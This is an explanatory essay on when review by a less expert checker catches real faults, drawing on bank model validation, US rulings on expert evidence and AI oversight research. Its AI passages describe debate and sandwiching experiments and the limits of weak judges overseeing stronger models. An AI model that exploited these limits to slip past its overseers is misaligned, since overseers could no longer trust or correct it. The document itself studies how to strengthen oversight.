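# What makes challenge by a less expert reviewer effective

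## What a less expert reviewer is asked to do

A less expert reviewer checks a piece of work with less information, specialist knowledge or ability than its author. Banks, courts, scientific journals and AI companies all rely on such reviewers, mostly because the author knows the work best and these institutions want someone else to check it. They hope for effective challenge, a term from US bank supervision for criticism that finds a real fault and gets it corrected, but they may get rubber-stamping, which is approval the reviewer would have given whether or not the work was sound.

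In a bank, the reviewer is a model validator, who examines the quantitative models that other specialists build to price loans or measure risk. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on a huge position in credit derivatives, and in its own report the bank partly blamed a spreadsheet, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). An error in one formula lowered the portfolio's Value at Risk, an estimate of how much the portfolio might lose in a bad period. A validator ought to find that error before traders rely on the figure.

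Trial judges have to rule on scientific evidence even though they are not scientists. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, two families claimed that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, and their experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and reanalyses of published human data. The US Supreme Court held in 1993 that the trial judge must decide whether such testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear, a duty known as gatekeeping.

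Journal reviewers often see little besides the paper. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine in Covid-19 patients that supposedly drew on the hospital records of about 96,000 people. About two weeks later, three of its four authors retracted it because Surgisphere, the company that held the records, would not give independent reviewers the full dataset.

The newest of these jobs is grading an AI system's answers. Contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini could once skip prompts far outside their expertise. In December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told them to stop skipping such prompts, rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better. Google replied that raters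 also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly change its algorithms.

These four kinds of reviewer differ in how much they know. Validators and peer reviewers are usually trained people who know less about the particular piece of work than its author does. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators revised in April 2026, calls the people who do the challenging "objective experts". Trial judges and many AI graders are lay people. A finding about one group may not apply to the other, partly because a "less expert" reviewer may lack any of at least three different things.

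### Three gaps

A reviewer can lack information that the author has, such as data, code or documents. The *Lancet* reviewers were in this position, however good they were at statistics. A bank that buys a model from an outside vendor can be in the same position because, as the Federal Reserve acknowledges, the vendor may withhold code, data or methodology as proprietary.

A reviewer can also have all the material but lack the specialist knowledge to judge it. A doctor grading an AI system's answer about contract law sees the whole answer but cannot tell whether the cited rule exists or applies.

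The remaining gap is in general ability. One person may be unable to follow a long argument that another constructed, even when both have the same documents and training. AI experiments create this gap deliberately by having a weak model judge a strong one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue before judges that ranged from human volunteers to small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B. They used public benchmark rankings, which they describe as a limited measure, as evidence that the arguing model was more able than the AI judges.

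People often confuse these gaps, but each has its own remedy. Disclosure closes an information gap. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) asked banks for documentation detailed enough that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it operates. But giving 96,000 hospital records to a trial judge who knows no statistics would barely help. Training the reviewer, or choosing a better one, closes a knowledge gap but doesn't give the reviewer access to records that a company withholds. Neither remedy helps much if the reviewer cannot keep the whole argument in mind. That reviewer needs the work broken into smaller pieces or a stronger colleague.

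Experiments suggest that debate, in which two experts or AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, helps more when the judge can check the debaters' claims. If the question is about a short story that only the debaters have read, one of them can quote the sentence that settles it, and the judge can see that it does. On a graduate-level chemistry question, both debaters can make claims that sound right, and the judge has nothing to test them against. Carro and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, report that debate beat one-sided advice when the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, but without such a text it did not consistently beat judges answering alone. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the same research, lists the lack of gains on closed-book questions among the main gaps in the evidence.

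It therefore helps to ask which gap an experiment created. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety benchmarks, examines two datasets that researchers commonly use for scalable oversight, meaning methods that let weaker supervisors judge the work of more capable AI systems. QuALITY contains questions about long passages, and experimenters create an information gap by hiding the passage or cutting the reading time. GPQA creates a knowledge gap with graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that its makers call "Google-proof". Neither is a good stand-in for an ability gap, where the work is too intricate for the judge to follow, although that gap probably matters most for very capable AI. Carro and colleagues point out that the reading task in QuALITY is not especially complex, and they kept their own questions structurally simple too.

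### Notice, say, be heeded

Challenge is effective only if the reviewer notices the fault, says so, and somebody with the power to change the work then acts on it. Closing a gap helps only with the first step. The bank regulators' list of requirements (competence, incentives and influence) matches these three steps fairly closely.

Because each step depends on the one before, the shares multiply:

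*faults corrected = share noticed × share of those reported × share of those acted on*

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer notices 30% of the faults in the work they review and reports 70% of those, and the author acts on 50% of the faults reported. Then 30% × 70% × 50% = 10.5% of the faults are corrected. Nearly nine in ten faults survive review, although each figure alone looks tolerable.

Doubling detection to 60% raises the result to 21%, and so does keeping detection the same and doubling the share of objections that the author acts on, from 50% to 100%. In this example, an organisation that wants better review might therefore do equally well by spending on more expert reviewers or by giving its present reviewers more authority. Improving reporting would help less, since a reviewer who mentioned every fault noticed would raise the total only to 15%. Institutions will differ in which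 stage has the most room for improvement, and a lack of expertise need not be the main limit.

If any step is zero, the product is zero and the process becomes rubber-stamping, even with an excellent reviewer. For example, if nobody ever acts on the reviewer's objections, the institution approves the work whether or not it is sound.

The formula treats the steps as independent, but in practice they influence each other. Reviewers may stop looking hard if nobody acts on what they say. A reviewer who starts to notice subtler faults may find them harder to explain, so the share acted on falls as the share noticed rises. Doubling one factor may therefore yield less than double the corrections, or more than double if new authority makes reviewers look harder.

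### Right and wrong objections

The reviewer described so far errs only by missing faults, but real reviewers also object to sound work. Two rates together describe a reviewer's performance. Sensitivity is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags; statisticians often report specificity instead, which is one minus this rate.

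Both figures can be compared with a third, the deference baseline. Deference means accepting the expert's conclusion without checking it, and the baseline is the accuracy a reviewer would reach by always deferring. If an expert is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who always defers is also right 80% of the time.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 reports arrive for review and 40 contain a serious fault. One reviewer has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The table compares that reviewer with two people who do not read the reports.

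| Reviewer | Faulty reports flagged (of 40) | Sound reports flagged (of 160) | Correct verdicts (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and judges | 24 | 32 | 152 (76%) |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 160 (80%) |
| Rejects everything | 40 | 160 | 40 (20%) |

The careful reader is less accurate than the deference baseline, but replacing the reader with automatic approval would usually be a bad decision, because the reader catches 24 of the 40 faults and automatic approval catches none. The reader also raises 32 false alarms, so the review is worthwhile whenever a missed fault does more than about a third more harm than a false alarm (32 ÷ 24 ≈ 1.33). In banking or medicine it generally does far more. Accuracy doesn't distinguish missed faults from false alarms or weigh their harm, so a study that reports only accuracy may be little help in judging whether the reviewers were useful.

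False alarms also lead authors to ignore objections, including the good ones. If only 10 of the 200 reports are faulty, the same reviewer flags 6 faulty reports and 38 sound ones, so about six in seven objections are wrong.

The deference baseline, the score a judge would get by always agreeing, depends on how the experimenters set up the task. In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. The experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. If an AI system instead chooses which answer to give, a judge who always agrees is as accurate as the system, which may be very accurate. A judge can easily score higher than they would unaided and still do worse than if they had always agreed.

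### How researchers measure effectiveness

The most direct method is the planted-error trial. Experimenters put known errors into a document, give it to reviewers, and count how many each reviewer finds. Because the experimenters know where the errors are, they can calculate sensitivity without arguing about what counts as a fault. However, a contradiction between a table and the text is easier to plant than a subtly wrong assumption that runs through a whole analysis, so the trial may measure how well reviewers find errors that are easy to plant. False alarms are also hard to count, because a reviewer who objects to something the experimenters did not plant may be right. The trial covers only whether reviewers notice and report errors, since no author has to decide whether to accept their objections.

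Researchers can also compare the reviewer's verdict with one that experts reach later, with more time or more data. Sometimes the later verdict comes from events, as when a bank compares a model's forecasts with what happened. This method uses real faults and can cover all three steps, since the record shows whether anyone changed the work. But experts disagree and can be wrong, and knowing how things turned out makes faults look more obvious to them than they were. The sample is also skewed, because people go back to work that failed conspicuously, and work that a reviewer stopped usually leaves no outcome to examine. With bank models, a bad model may look sound for a long time, since the Federal Reserve warned in 2011 that risk estimates can grow too optimistic in good years, when the data contain little stress.

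Even an answer key may be wrong. Carro and colleagues took the true statements in their debates from reliable specialist sources and wrote the false ones themselves, but no domain expert checked the result.

AI researchers devised a method called sandwiching for their own version of the problem. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, though *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, traces the idea to Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell in 2019. The name refers to the AI model's position between ordinary people, who are less capable than it at some task, and experts, who are more capable. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set out the procedure in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model using the oversight technique being tested, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written.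 Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts judge how well they did, comparing the result with what careful expert supervision would have achieved. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) expresses the outcome as the gap between non-expert and expert supervision, with a smaller gap indicating a better technique.

Cotra used medical advice as an example, asking whether a group of people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only appropriate advice without consulting a clinician or a medical textbook. They might ask the model the same question in many ways and accept only the answers it gives consistently. Clinicians would then grade the model's advice.

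Bowman and colleagues ran a reduced version in which participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key took the place of the experts. One task imitated missing knowledge with exam questions from a test set called MMLU, many of which require specialised knowledge. The other imitated missing information by allowing participants five minutes with a QuALITY story of about 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants with the model's help did better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided. The result is encouraging, but the group was very small, with five participants per task, each answering 100 questions.

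The results include only four of the five participants in each group. The fifth scored so well without help (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others, and 89% against 49% on the stories) that he or she beat the model's best result. The researchers excluded both people because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. This is fair under the method, but it limits the finding to people who know less than the model by a suitable margin.

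A more serious difficulty is that sandwiching needs a top layer of experts who are better than the model, or at least an answer key that somebody trusts, while its purpose is to prepare for systems that no expert can check. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains the hope that if a technique lifts non-experts to expert level, it would lift experts beyond that level. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment cannot confirm it. We also learn little from sandwiching about whether a reviewer's challenge would be heeded, because the non-expert's verdict is final and there is no author to overrule it.

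### Four views of what matters most

People disagree about where to put the effort in these settings. Some think no procedure can replace expertise, because a reviewer who does not know the field will miss the faults that matter. Others put independence, motive and authority first, arguing that people inside an institution often notice a fault but keep quiet or are ignored. Defenders of the adversarial trial, and now of AI debate, expect even a lay judge to reach the truth after hearing opposing experts attack each other's claims. Still others would make the expert responsible for presenting the work in a form that a less expert reviewer can check.

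## The view that expertise cannot be replaced

A reviewer from outside a field can understand every sentence of an expert's report and still miss an assumption that any specialist would have questioned. People who think expertise cannot be replaced believe this is what usually happens, so they would want a reviewer who knows the subject, as US bank regulators do when they ask for "objective experts".

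US courts are a good place to examine this view because the law requires judges to review expert evidence as laypeople. A bank without a competent validator can hire one, but a trial judge must rule on whatever case arrives, which may depend on toxicology one month and tyre engineering the next.

### What the Supreme Court asked of trial judges

Before *Daubert*, many courts followed *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a court admitted a scientific technique only if it was generally accepted in its field. The lower courts used this test to reject the two families' claim about Bendectin. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts disagreed, but they had not published their reanalyses of the human data or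 put them through peer review.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced *Frye*. Under Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony, gatekeeping meant checking that an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid and that it fitted the facts of the case. Blackmun offered some factors to consider, and said that they were not a definitive checklist:

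- whether anyone can test the theory, and whether anyone has. Blackmun connected this with falsifiability, the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could refute;
- whether the work has been through peer review and publication;
- the known or potential rate of error;
- whether there are standards controlling how people apply the technique;
- general acceptance, which had been the whole of the old test.

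A judge can settle questions about peer review and general acceptance by finding out what other scientists think, but has to look at the method itself for questions about testing, error rates and standards.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that *Frye* no longer applied but objected to the rest of the guidance. He did not think the rule gave judges the obligation or the authority to become "amateur scientists". He also said he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its falsifiability, and suspected that some federal judges would not know either.

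The case went back to the court of appeals, where Judge Alex Kozinski complained in 1995 that judges now had to resolve disputes among well-credentialed scientists on matters squarely within the scientists' expertise. His panel still ruled against the families, partly because their experts had formed their opinions for the lawsuit and had never published them. A judge can establish both of these facts without knowing any embryology.

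Two later decisions widened the judge's role as gatekeeper. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. Rehnquist, this time writing for the Court, upheld the trial judge's exclusion of the electrician's experts. He held that appeal courts should overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, and that a judge may exclude testimony when the gap between an expert's data and conclusion is too great. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a fatal blowout. An engineer had examined the tyre by sight and touch and concluded that it failed because of a defect, not underinflation. The Court upheld his exclusion too, and extended gatekeeping from science to all expert testimony. Judges were to ask whether an expert had been as rigorous as a practitioner in the field would be, but a judge unfamiliar with tyre engineering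 may not know how rigorous tyre engineers are.

In *Joiner*, the experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses of PCBs by injection and had developed a different kind of tumour from the electrician's. They also cited four studies of people. In one, the researchers had declined to link the lung cancer deaths to the plant they were studying. Another concerned workers exposed to mineral oil and did not mention PCBs. A careful lay reader could find these problems in an afternoon. But Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented in part, pointed out that the experts had weighed all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks. A judge who takes studies one at a time may find a real weakness in each and still be wrong about what they support together. It therefore takes some knowledge of toxicology to tell whether the court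 caught a real fault or raised a false alarm.

### Why a non-expert cannot weigh the reasons

Rehnquist expressed a worry about judges but gave no argument for it. *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, had already given one. The paper concerns anyone who believes something on an expert's word.

An expert may believe a claim because she has gathered data and has the training to interpret them. A layperson has neither, and often could not acquire them in a reasonable time. He may have good reason to think that she has good reasons, but he still does not have those reasons himself and cannot judge whether they are strong. If he prefers his own untrained judgment to hers, he is relying on the worse of the two. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. Experts also have to rely on one another in this way. Hardwig discussed a physics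 paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it alone.

On Hardwig's account, then, deference is often the sensible course. In court that advice runs out quickly, because there are usually two experts and they disagree. Scott Brewer, a legal philosopher, took up this case in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). His argument goes roughly as follows:

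1. A judge or juror who lacks the relevant knowledge has to choose between two experts who contradict each other.
2. The chooser could weigh the experts' scientific reasons, but doing that well takes the knowledge that is missing.
3. General logic helps if one expert contradicts himself. Competent experts seldom do so on the point that matters.
4. Credentials help if only one side has them. Lawyers on both sides hire people with good ones, and to know how much a given credential is worth, the chooser needs to know something about the field, or must trust yet another expert.
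5. That leaves manner. A confident, pleasant witness may be wrong, and lawyers choose witnesses partly for being confident and pleasant.
6. The choice may turn out right, but not for any reason connected with the science.

Brewer thought this was a legal wrong as well as an intellectual one. People can lose their livelihood or their liberty on a finding of fact, and he argued that they are owed a finding that is not arbitrary, which he called intellectual due process. He was drawn to a remedy in which the same person has both the legal authority to decide and the scientific competence to understand what is at issue. If he is right, cross-examination cannot make up for a decision-maker's inability to understand the answers.

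The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is too strong as stated. An expert's case is usually a series of linked claims, and a layperson can check some of them. For example, a layperson can see that a study of mineral oil is not a study of PCBs. But the layperson often cannot tell how much a faulty claim matters to the whole case, which was Stevens's complaint. The argument is therefore most convincing against the idea that a lay reviewer can reach a sound overall verdict, and much less convincing as a claim that the reviewer will notice nothing wrong.

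### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman answered the pessimists in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He accepted that a specialist's claims are often esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot assess them directly. But the novice may be able to assess the specialists themselves, using facts that anyone can check. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence for this, and the right-hand column below describes how a dishonest or merely ambitious expert might fake each one.

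| Evidence | What the novice can look at | How an expert could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether one expert rebuts the other's objections and leaves the other without an answer | Rehearse, reply quickly, sound sure |
| Agreement | How many other experts take the same side | Recruit allies, or count followers as independent voices |
| Appraisal by other experts | Degrees, posts, prizes, professional standing | Use a real credential from a neighbouring field, or one from a lax body |
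| Interests and biases | Who pays the expert, and what the expert stands to gain | Conceal the payment or route it through a third party |
| Track record | How often the expert has been right before | Publicise the successes and keep predictions vague |

Performance in argument is the easiest kind of evidence to fake. Goldman himself noted that a quick, smooth reply might reflect skill in debate more than the truth, so much of Brewer's objection to relying on demeanour applies here too.

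Counting the experts who agree can mislead a novice even if every expert is honest. An endorsement should count according to how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that two experts investigate independently and each is four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. A novice who starts at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80%, after the first endorsement and to 16 to 1, or about 94%, after the second. If the second expert merely repeats the first, the second endorsement is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the novice should stay at 80%, however many such followers there are. The novice therefore has to find out how the experts came to agree, and an expert with loyal students or a generous sponsor has a strong incentive to hide this.

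Goldman thought past performance might be the novice's best evidence, and it seems the hardest to fake, at least where somebody other than the expert keeps a complete record. Novices can use it because anyone can later check some claims that only experts can assess at first. Only an astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse years ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens that day. After enough correct predictions, a person who knows no astronomy has excellent grounds for trusting astronomers.

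Many courtroom questions can't be checked against later events the way an eclipse prediction can. Nothing that happens later will reveal whether Bendectin caused a particular child's injury, so an expert can testify on such questions for thirty years without building a track record. Goldman's own conclusion was mixed. He showed that a novice can sometimes have good reasons for choosing one expert over another, which refutes the claim that the choice is always arbitrary, but he didn't show that the evidence will be available in the cases where a court needs it. Even when it is available, it helps the novice decide which expert to trust, but not find any fault in the expert's work.

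### Asking what the experts believe

Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would stop asking lay people to assess the science. Under his proposal in *The Consensus Rule* (2022), jurors in the Bendectin case would decide whether the relevant scientific community believes that the drug causes birth defects, rather than deciding for themselves whether it does.

The proposal resembles *Frye*, under which a judge used general acceptance to decide whether jurors could hear about a technique, but Cheng would remove the judge's screening and have the people who decide the case defer to the expert community on the substance. This is attractive because a community's belief is a social fact, which jurors can learn about from review articles, statements by professional bodies, surveys of researchers, or witnesses who describe the state of the field and not just their own opinion. A witness's charm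 would then do little to help a theory that the community does not share.

Probably the most damaging objection is that someone must still decide whose beliefs count. Practitioners of a weak method generally believe in it, and courts admitted several criticised forensic methods partly on the word of the people who practised them. A wider community that includes statisticians and research scientists may judge the same method quite differently. Choosing between the two communities requires some judgment about who really knows, which is the problem Cheng hoped to avoid.

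Many disputes also concern a question on which no community has a view. Scientists may agree about PCBs in general, but they have no consensus about why one tyre on one minivan failed. In such cases, the rule could settle the background science but would leave the contested step to the witnesses.

Critics add that a consensus may be mistaken or years behind the best work, and that an industry can pay to make a settled question look open. Cheng can fairly reply that his rule should be compared with a lay jury or judge assessing the science unaided, not with perfect knowledge, and that a field's settled opinion is usually more likely to be right than theirs. The deference baseline rests on the same reasoning and has the same drawback. A court that always defers to a field will catch a witness who departs from it but not an error that the whole field shares. Some people also think the jury's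 right to decide the facts is worth some loss of accuracy, and for them better figures on accuracy would not settle the matter.

### How well trial judges do

This view depends on judges being unable to evaluate scientific methods. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues examined whether they can in *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), a national survey of 400 state trial judges. Around nine in ten judges called each of the *Daubert* factors useful. The researchers then asked the judges how they would apply the factors, and coded whether their answers showed understanding. About 5% clearly understood falsifiability and 4% error rate, while 71% clearly understood peer review and 82% general acceptance.

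The survey did not count vague answers as clear understanding, so its low figures do not show that 95% of judges held a false belief about falsifiability. It also partly tested vocabulary. Rehnquist would presumably have failed it, but he could see what was wrong with citing a mineral oil study. Still, judges did well on the factors that refer them to other scientists' opinions and badly on the ones that require them to think about the method for themselves.

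Judges' preferences have moved the same way. In *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, Jurs (2015) asked state trial judges in six states which factors they found helpful. Of the 158 who completed the survey, 96% chose general acceptance and 70% chose error rate, the least popular of the five. Only about one in six of the invited judges took part, and they may well have been the more interested ones. Three of the six states still used the *Frye* standard, under which general acceptance is the legal test. Even so, many judges seem to have already been doing something close to what Cheng recommends, though informally.

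Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) ran a more direct test, in effect a planted-error trial. They gave 144 Florida judges a written summary of a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to testify about an experiment. Some judges read about a sound experiment. Others read about one that lacked a control group, contained a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or used an assistant who knew which condition each participant was in and could have influenced them. The researchers also varied whether the work had been published after peer review.

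Neither the flaws nor the peer review reliably affected whether judges would admit the evidence, and about 17% would have admitted it. Judges excluded roughly 83% of the flawed versions (their sensitivity) and about the same share of the sound ones (their false-alarm rate), so their rulings carried almost no information about quality. Someone shown only the results for the flawed versions might have been impressed. So few judges would admit anything that there was little room for a difference to appear, and a judge might have excluded even a perfect experiment as irrelevant to the case. These limitations weaken the finding, but they don't show that the judges could tell sound work from flawed work.

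*The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014), by John Meixner and Shari Diamond, examined about 200 federal district court opinions and reached a conclusion more favorable to judges. Judges seldom discussed an error rate as a number, which fits the surveys. They much more often discussed ways in which the expert's method might have gone wrong, such as an alternative cause that the expert had not ruled out or a measurement that could not support the conclusion. A judge who cannot define "error rate" may therefore still be able to consider how a method could produce errors. Meixner and Diamond treated these discussions as implicit attention to error, and argued that such attention played a larger part in rulings than a search for the phrase "error rate" would suggest.

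These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kovera and McAuliff's judges read a summary and had to spot the missing control group unprompted. The judges in Meixner and Diamond's cases had briefs from lawyers who wanted the expert excluded, and often an opposing expert had told those lawyers what to attack. Some of the insight in the opinions may therefore have come from the briefs. An opinion is also a justification written after the decision, and the study had no known set of errors to compare the opinions with, so it cannot show that the errors the judges discussed were real or were the most important ones. On this evidence, trial judges are poor at finding a methodological flaw alone, which supports the view that expertise is indispensable. But they can discuss a flaw that somebody has pointed out, so the expertise may not have to be the reviewer's own.

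Rule 706 already lets judges get expert help by appointing an expert who works for the court rather than either side, but they seldom do so. Of the judges in Jurs's survey who had ruled on a challenge to an expert's reliability, 86% had held a hearing with testimony and 54% had questioned a witness from the bench, but only 9 of 118 (7.6%) had ever used an independent expert. In 1993, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that about one in five federal judges had appointed one. Many of the others thought the practice intruded on a system in which the parties present the evidence.

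A judge who appoints an expert still has to choose the right one, which is Goldman's problem again. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was coordinating thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, dealt with this by having a committee of neutral advisers nominate candidates. His panel of four scientists reported two years later that the evidence did not support a link between implants and systemic disease. This careful and expensive process made sense because thousands of claims depended on the same scientific question, which is true of few disputes.

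### The rules since 2023

Despite the low opinion of judges' abilities, the rule-makers have not asked less of them. Since 1 December 2023, Rule 702 has expressly required the party offering an expert to show the court that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. Judge Jesse Furman, in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight. Judges in those courts let the expert testify and left jurors to decide how good the method was.

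The official note to the amendment defends gatekeeping because jurors may lack the specialised knowledge to see when an expert has gone further than the method allows. The surveys suggest that many judges lack it too, so gatekeeping moves the decision from one layperson to another. There is still some case for it, because a judge has more time, can ask for further briefs and must usually give reasons.

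AI systems can now produce the kind of analysis an expert would give, but nobody can question them on the witness stand. If a human expert relies on an AI system, the expert must meet the reliability standards of Rule 702. There is a gap when someone without expertise presents the output, such as a witness who reports a facial recognition match but, in Furman's phrase, merely "pressed the button". The advisory committee, the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the evidence rules, proposed Rule 707 in 2025 to close this gap. A party offering such output without an expert would have to meet the same reliability standards as a human expert.

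More than 70 written comments followed, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Some commenters saw no need for the rule. One witness, in testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), thought it unlikely that anyone would try to present technical AI output to a court without an expert. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that this was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Another worry was that the rule would encourage parties to do without human experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this".

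The comments also divided over whether AI output should ever be admitted without an expert. Some wanted an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could establish reliability by themselves. The committee's revised draft would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, and the draft note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, unless an expert can describe how the system was trained and validation studies show that it seldom errs.

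That compromise is sensible in principle, but in practice it would depend heavily on error rates, which only 4% of the judges in the Gatowski survey clearly understood. A judge would also have to decide whether the tests resembled the case at hand and whether the training data represented the right population. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that lobbies on court rules, questioned in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can properly test the admitted evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The committee shares this concern, and its draft note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable.

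On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to advance proposed Rule 707. It decided to have technology experts and specialists in AI and law examine the revised draft in the autumn, and to ask whether any rule was needed. The revised draft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no form of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

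*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee opened its 15 October meeting in Boston with a panel of experts on deepfakes. The committee adopted no new rule that autumn. It had been drafting a separate provision, Rule 901(c), that would let a party with real evidence of AI fabrication force the other side to prove an item more likely than not authentic. Five days after the meeting, that provision was still an unapproved working draft. Rule 707 seems to have fared no better. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Jeffrey Bellin, another Vanderbilt law professor, already writes of Rule 707 as a proposal that did not survive public comment. In an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he suggests extending the hearsay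 rule instead. Witnesses generally may not testify to what another person told them, and Bellin would apply the same restriction to what an AI system told them, with exceptions for the kinds of output that courts should hear.

The deepfake panel also exposed a limit to what expertise can do. Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect there ever to be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Hers is a prediction from one company, and other specialists sat on the panel. If she is right, though, a judge would gain little from having even the best image analyst in the country inspect an image. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight signs that might justify an inquiry into a suspect recording. Brinsa counts at most two that a person could see or hear in the recording. The rest concern its history and context, such as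 missing metadata, a gap in the chain of custody, or independent evidence that contradicts it. A judge may need help to read metadata, but can ask who had the file and when without an expert.

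## The view that independence, motive and authority decide

People who put independence, motive and authority first think most failures of review start with reviewers who lack independence or authority. A trial judge who distrusts a recording can exclude it, and no party to the case can dismiss the judge for doing so. Few reviewers inside a company are so secure. A bank's model validator may know far more statistics than a judge, but has the same employer as the traders whose model is under review, and often needs a senior manager's backing before anyone changes the model.

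US bank supervisors have written the fullest version of this view, and the $6 billion loss at JPMorgan Chase is probably its best-documented case.

### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011 (SR 11-7 and OCC 2011-12). In it, the Federal Reserve assigned effective challenge to "objective, informed parties".

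The regulators made effective challenge depend on "incentives, competence, and influence". They said incentives are stronger when the challengers are separate from the developers, and when pay and corporate culture support criticism. Validators should have no stake in whether a model passes, and a bank can tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. The Federal Reserve added that independence is "not an end in itself". Separate reporting lines may help, but supervisors should judge independence by what reviewers do and what happens as a result. Developers may do some of the validation work, provided an independent party reviews it critically and does further checks.

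Competence means technical knowledge, modelling skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. A good statistician who had never seen a credit derivative would fall short. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the bank and support from senior managers. As evidence of influence, the regulators suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had led the bank to change a model or how it used one. This test is usefully concrete, but the count can mislead, because a bank that builds good models needs few changes and an overcautious validator may force many.

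The regulators warned banks not to rely on questions from the people who use a model every day, though they agreed that such questions can be healthy. These users know the market and suffer when the model is wrong, but they may not bother to object if the model hardly affects their results, or if changing it would be expensive or bad for their business. They concentrate on the parts that affect their own measured performance or pay. They also seldom question a result that gives them an advantage, and may think a model is safe merely because the decisions based on it have made money.

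One-sided criticism can leave a model more biased, even if every objection is correct. In an invented example, a bank's models contain 100 errors, 50 that overstate risk and 50 that understate it. Traders dislike overstated risk because it restricts their trading, so they report 40 of the errors that overstate risk and only 5 of those that understate it. The bank corrects all 45. Of the 55 errors that remain, 45 understate risk and 10 overstate it, so they no longer roughly cancel out.

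### What the regulators changed in 2026

In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The table compares the main clauses of the old text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who challenges | "Objective, informed parties" | "Objective experts" |
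| What challengers need | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence in the organisation |
| Motives | Separation from developers, pay and culture | Independence, and clear accountability for conflicts of interest |
| Criticism from model users | Useful, but often weak, partial and one-sided | Useful |
| Organisational structure | Separate reporting lines can help, but outcomes count | Quality depends on the rigour of the review and not on structure |
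| Use before validation | Possible if, for instance, data are too scarce, with other controls | Also possible for an urgent business need, with other controls |
| Status | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | Non-compliance alone brings no supervisory criticism |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

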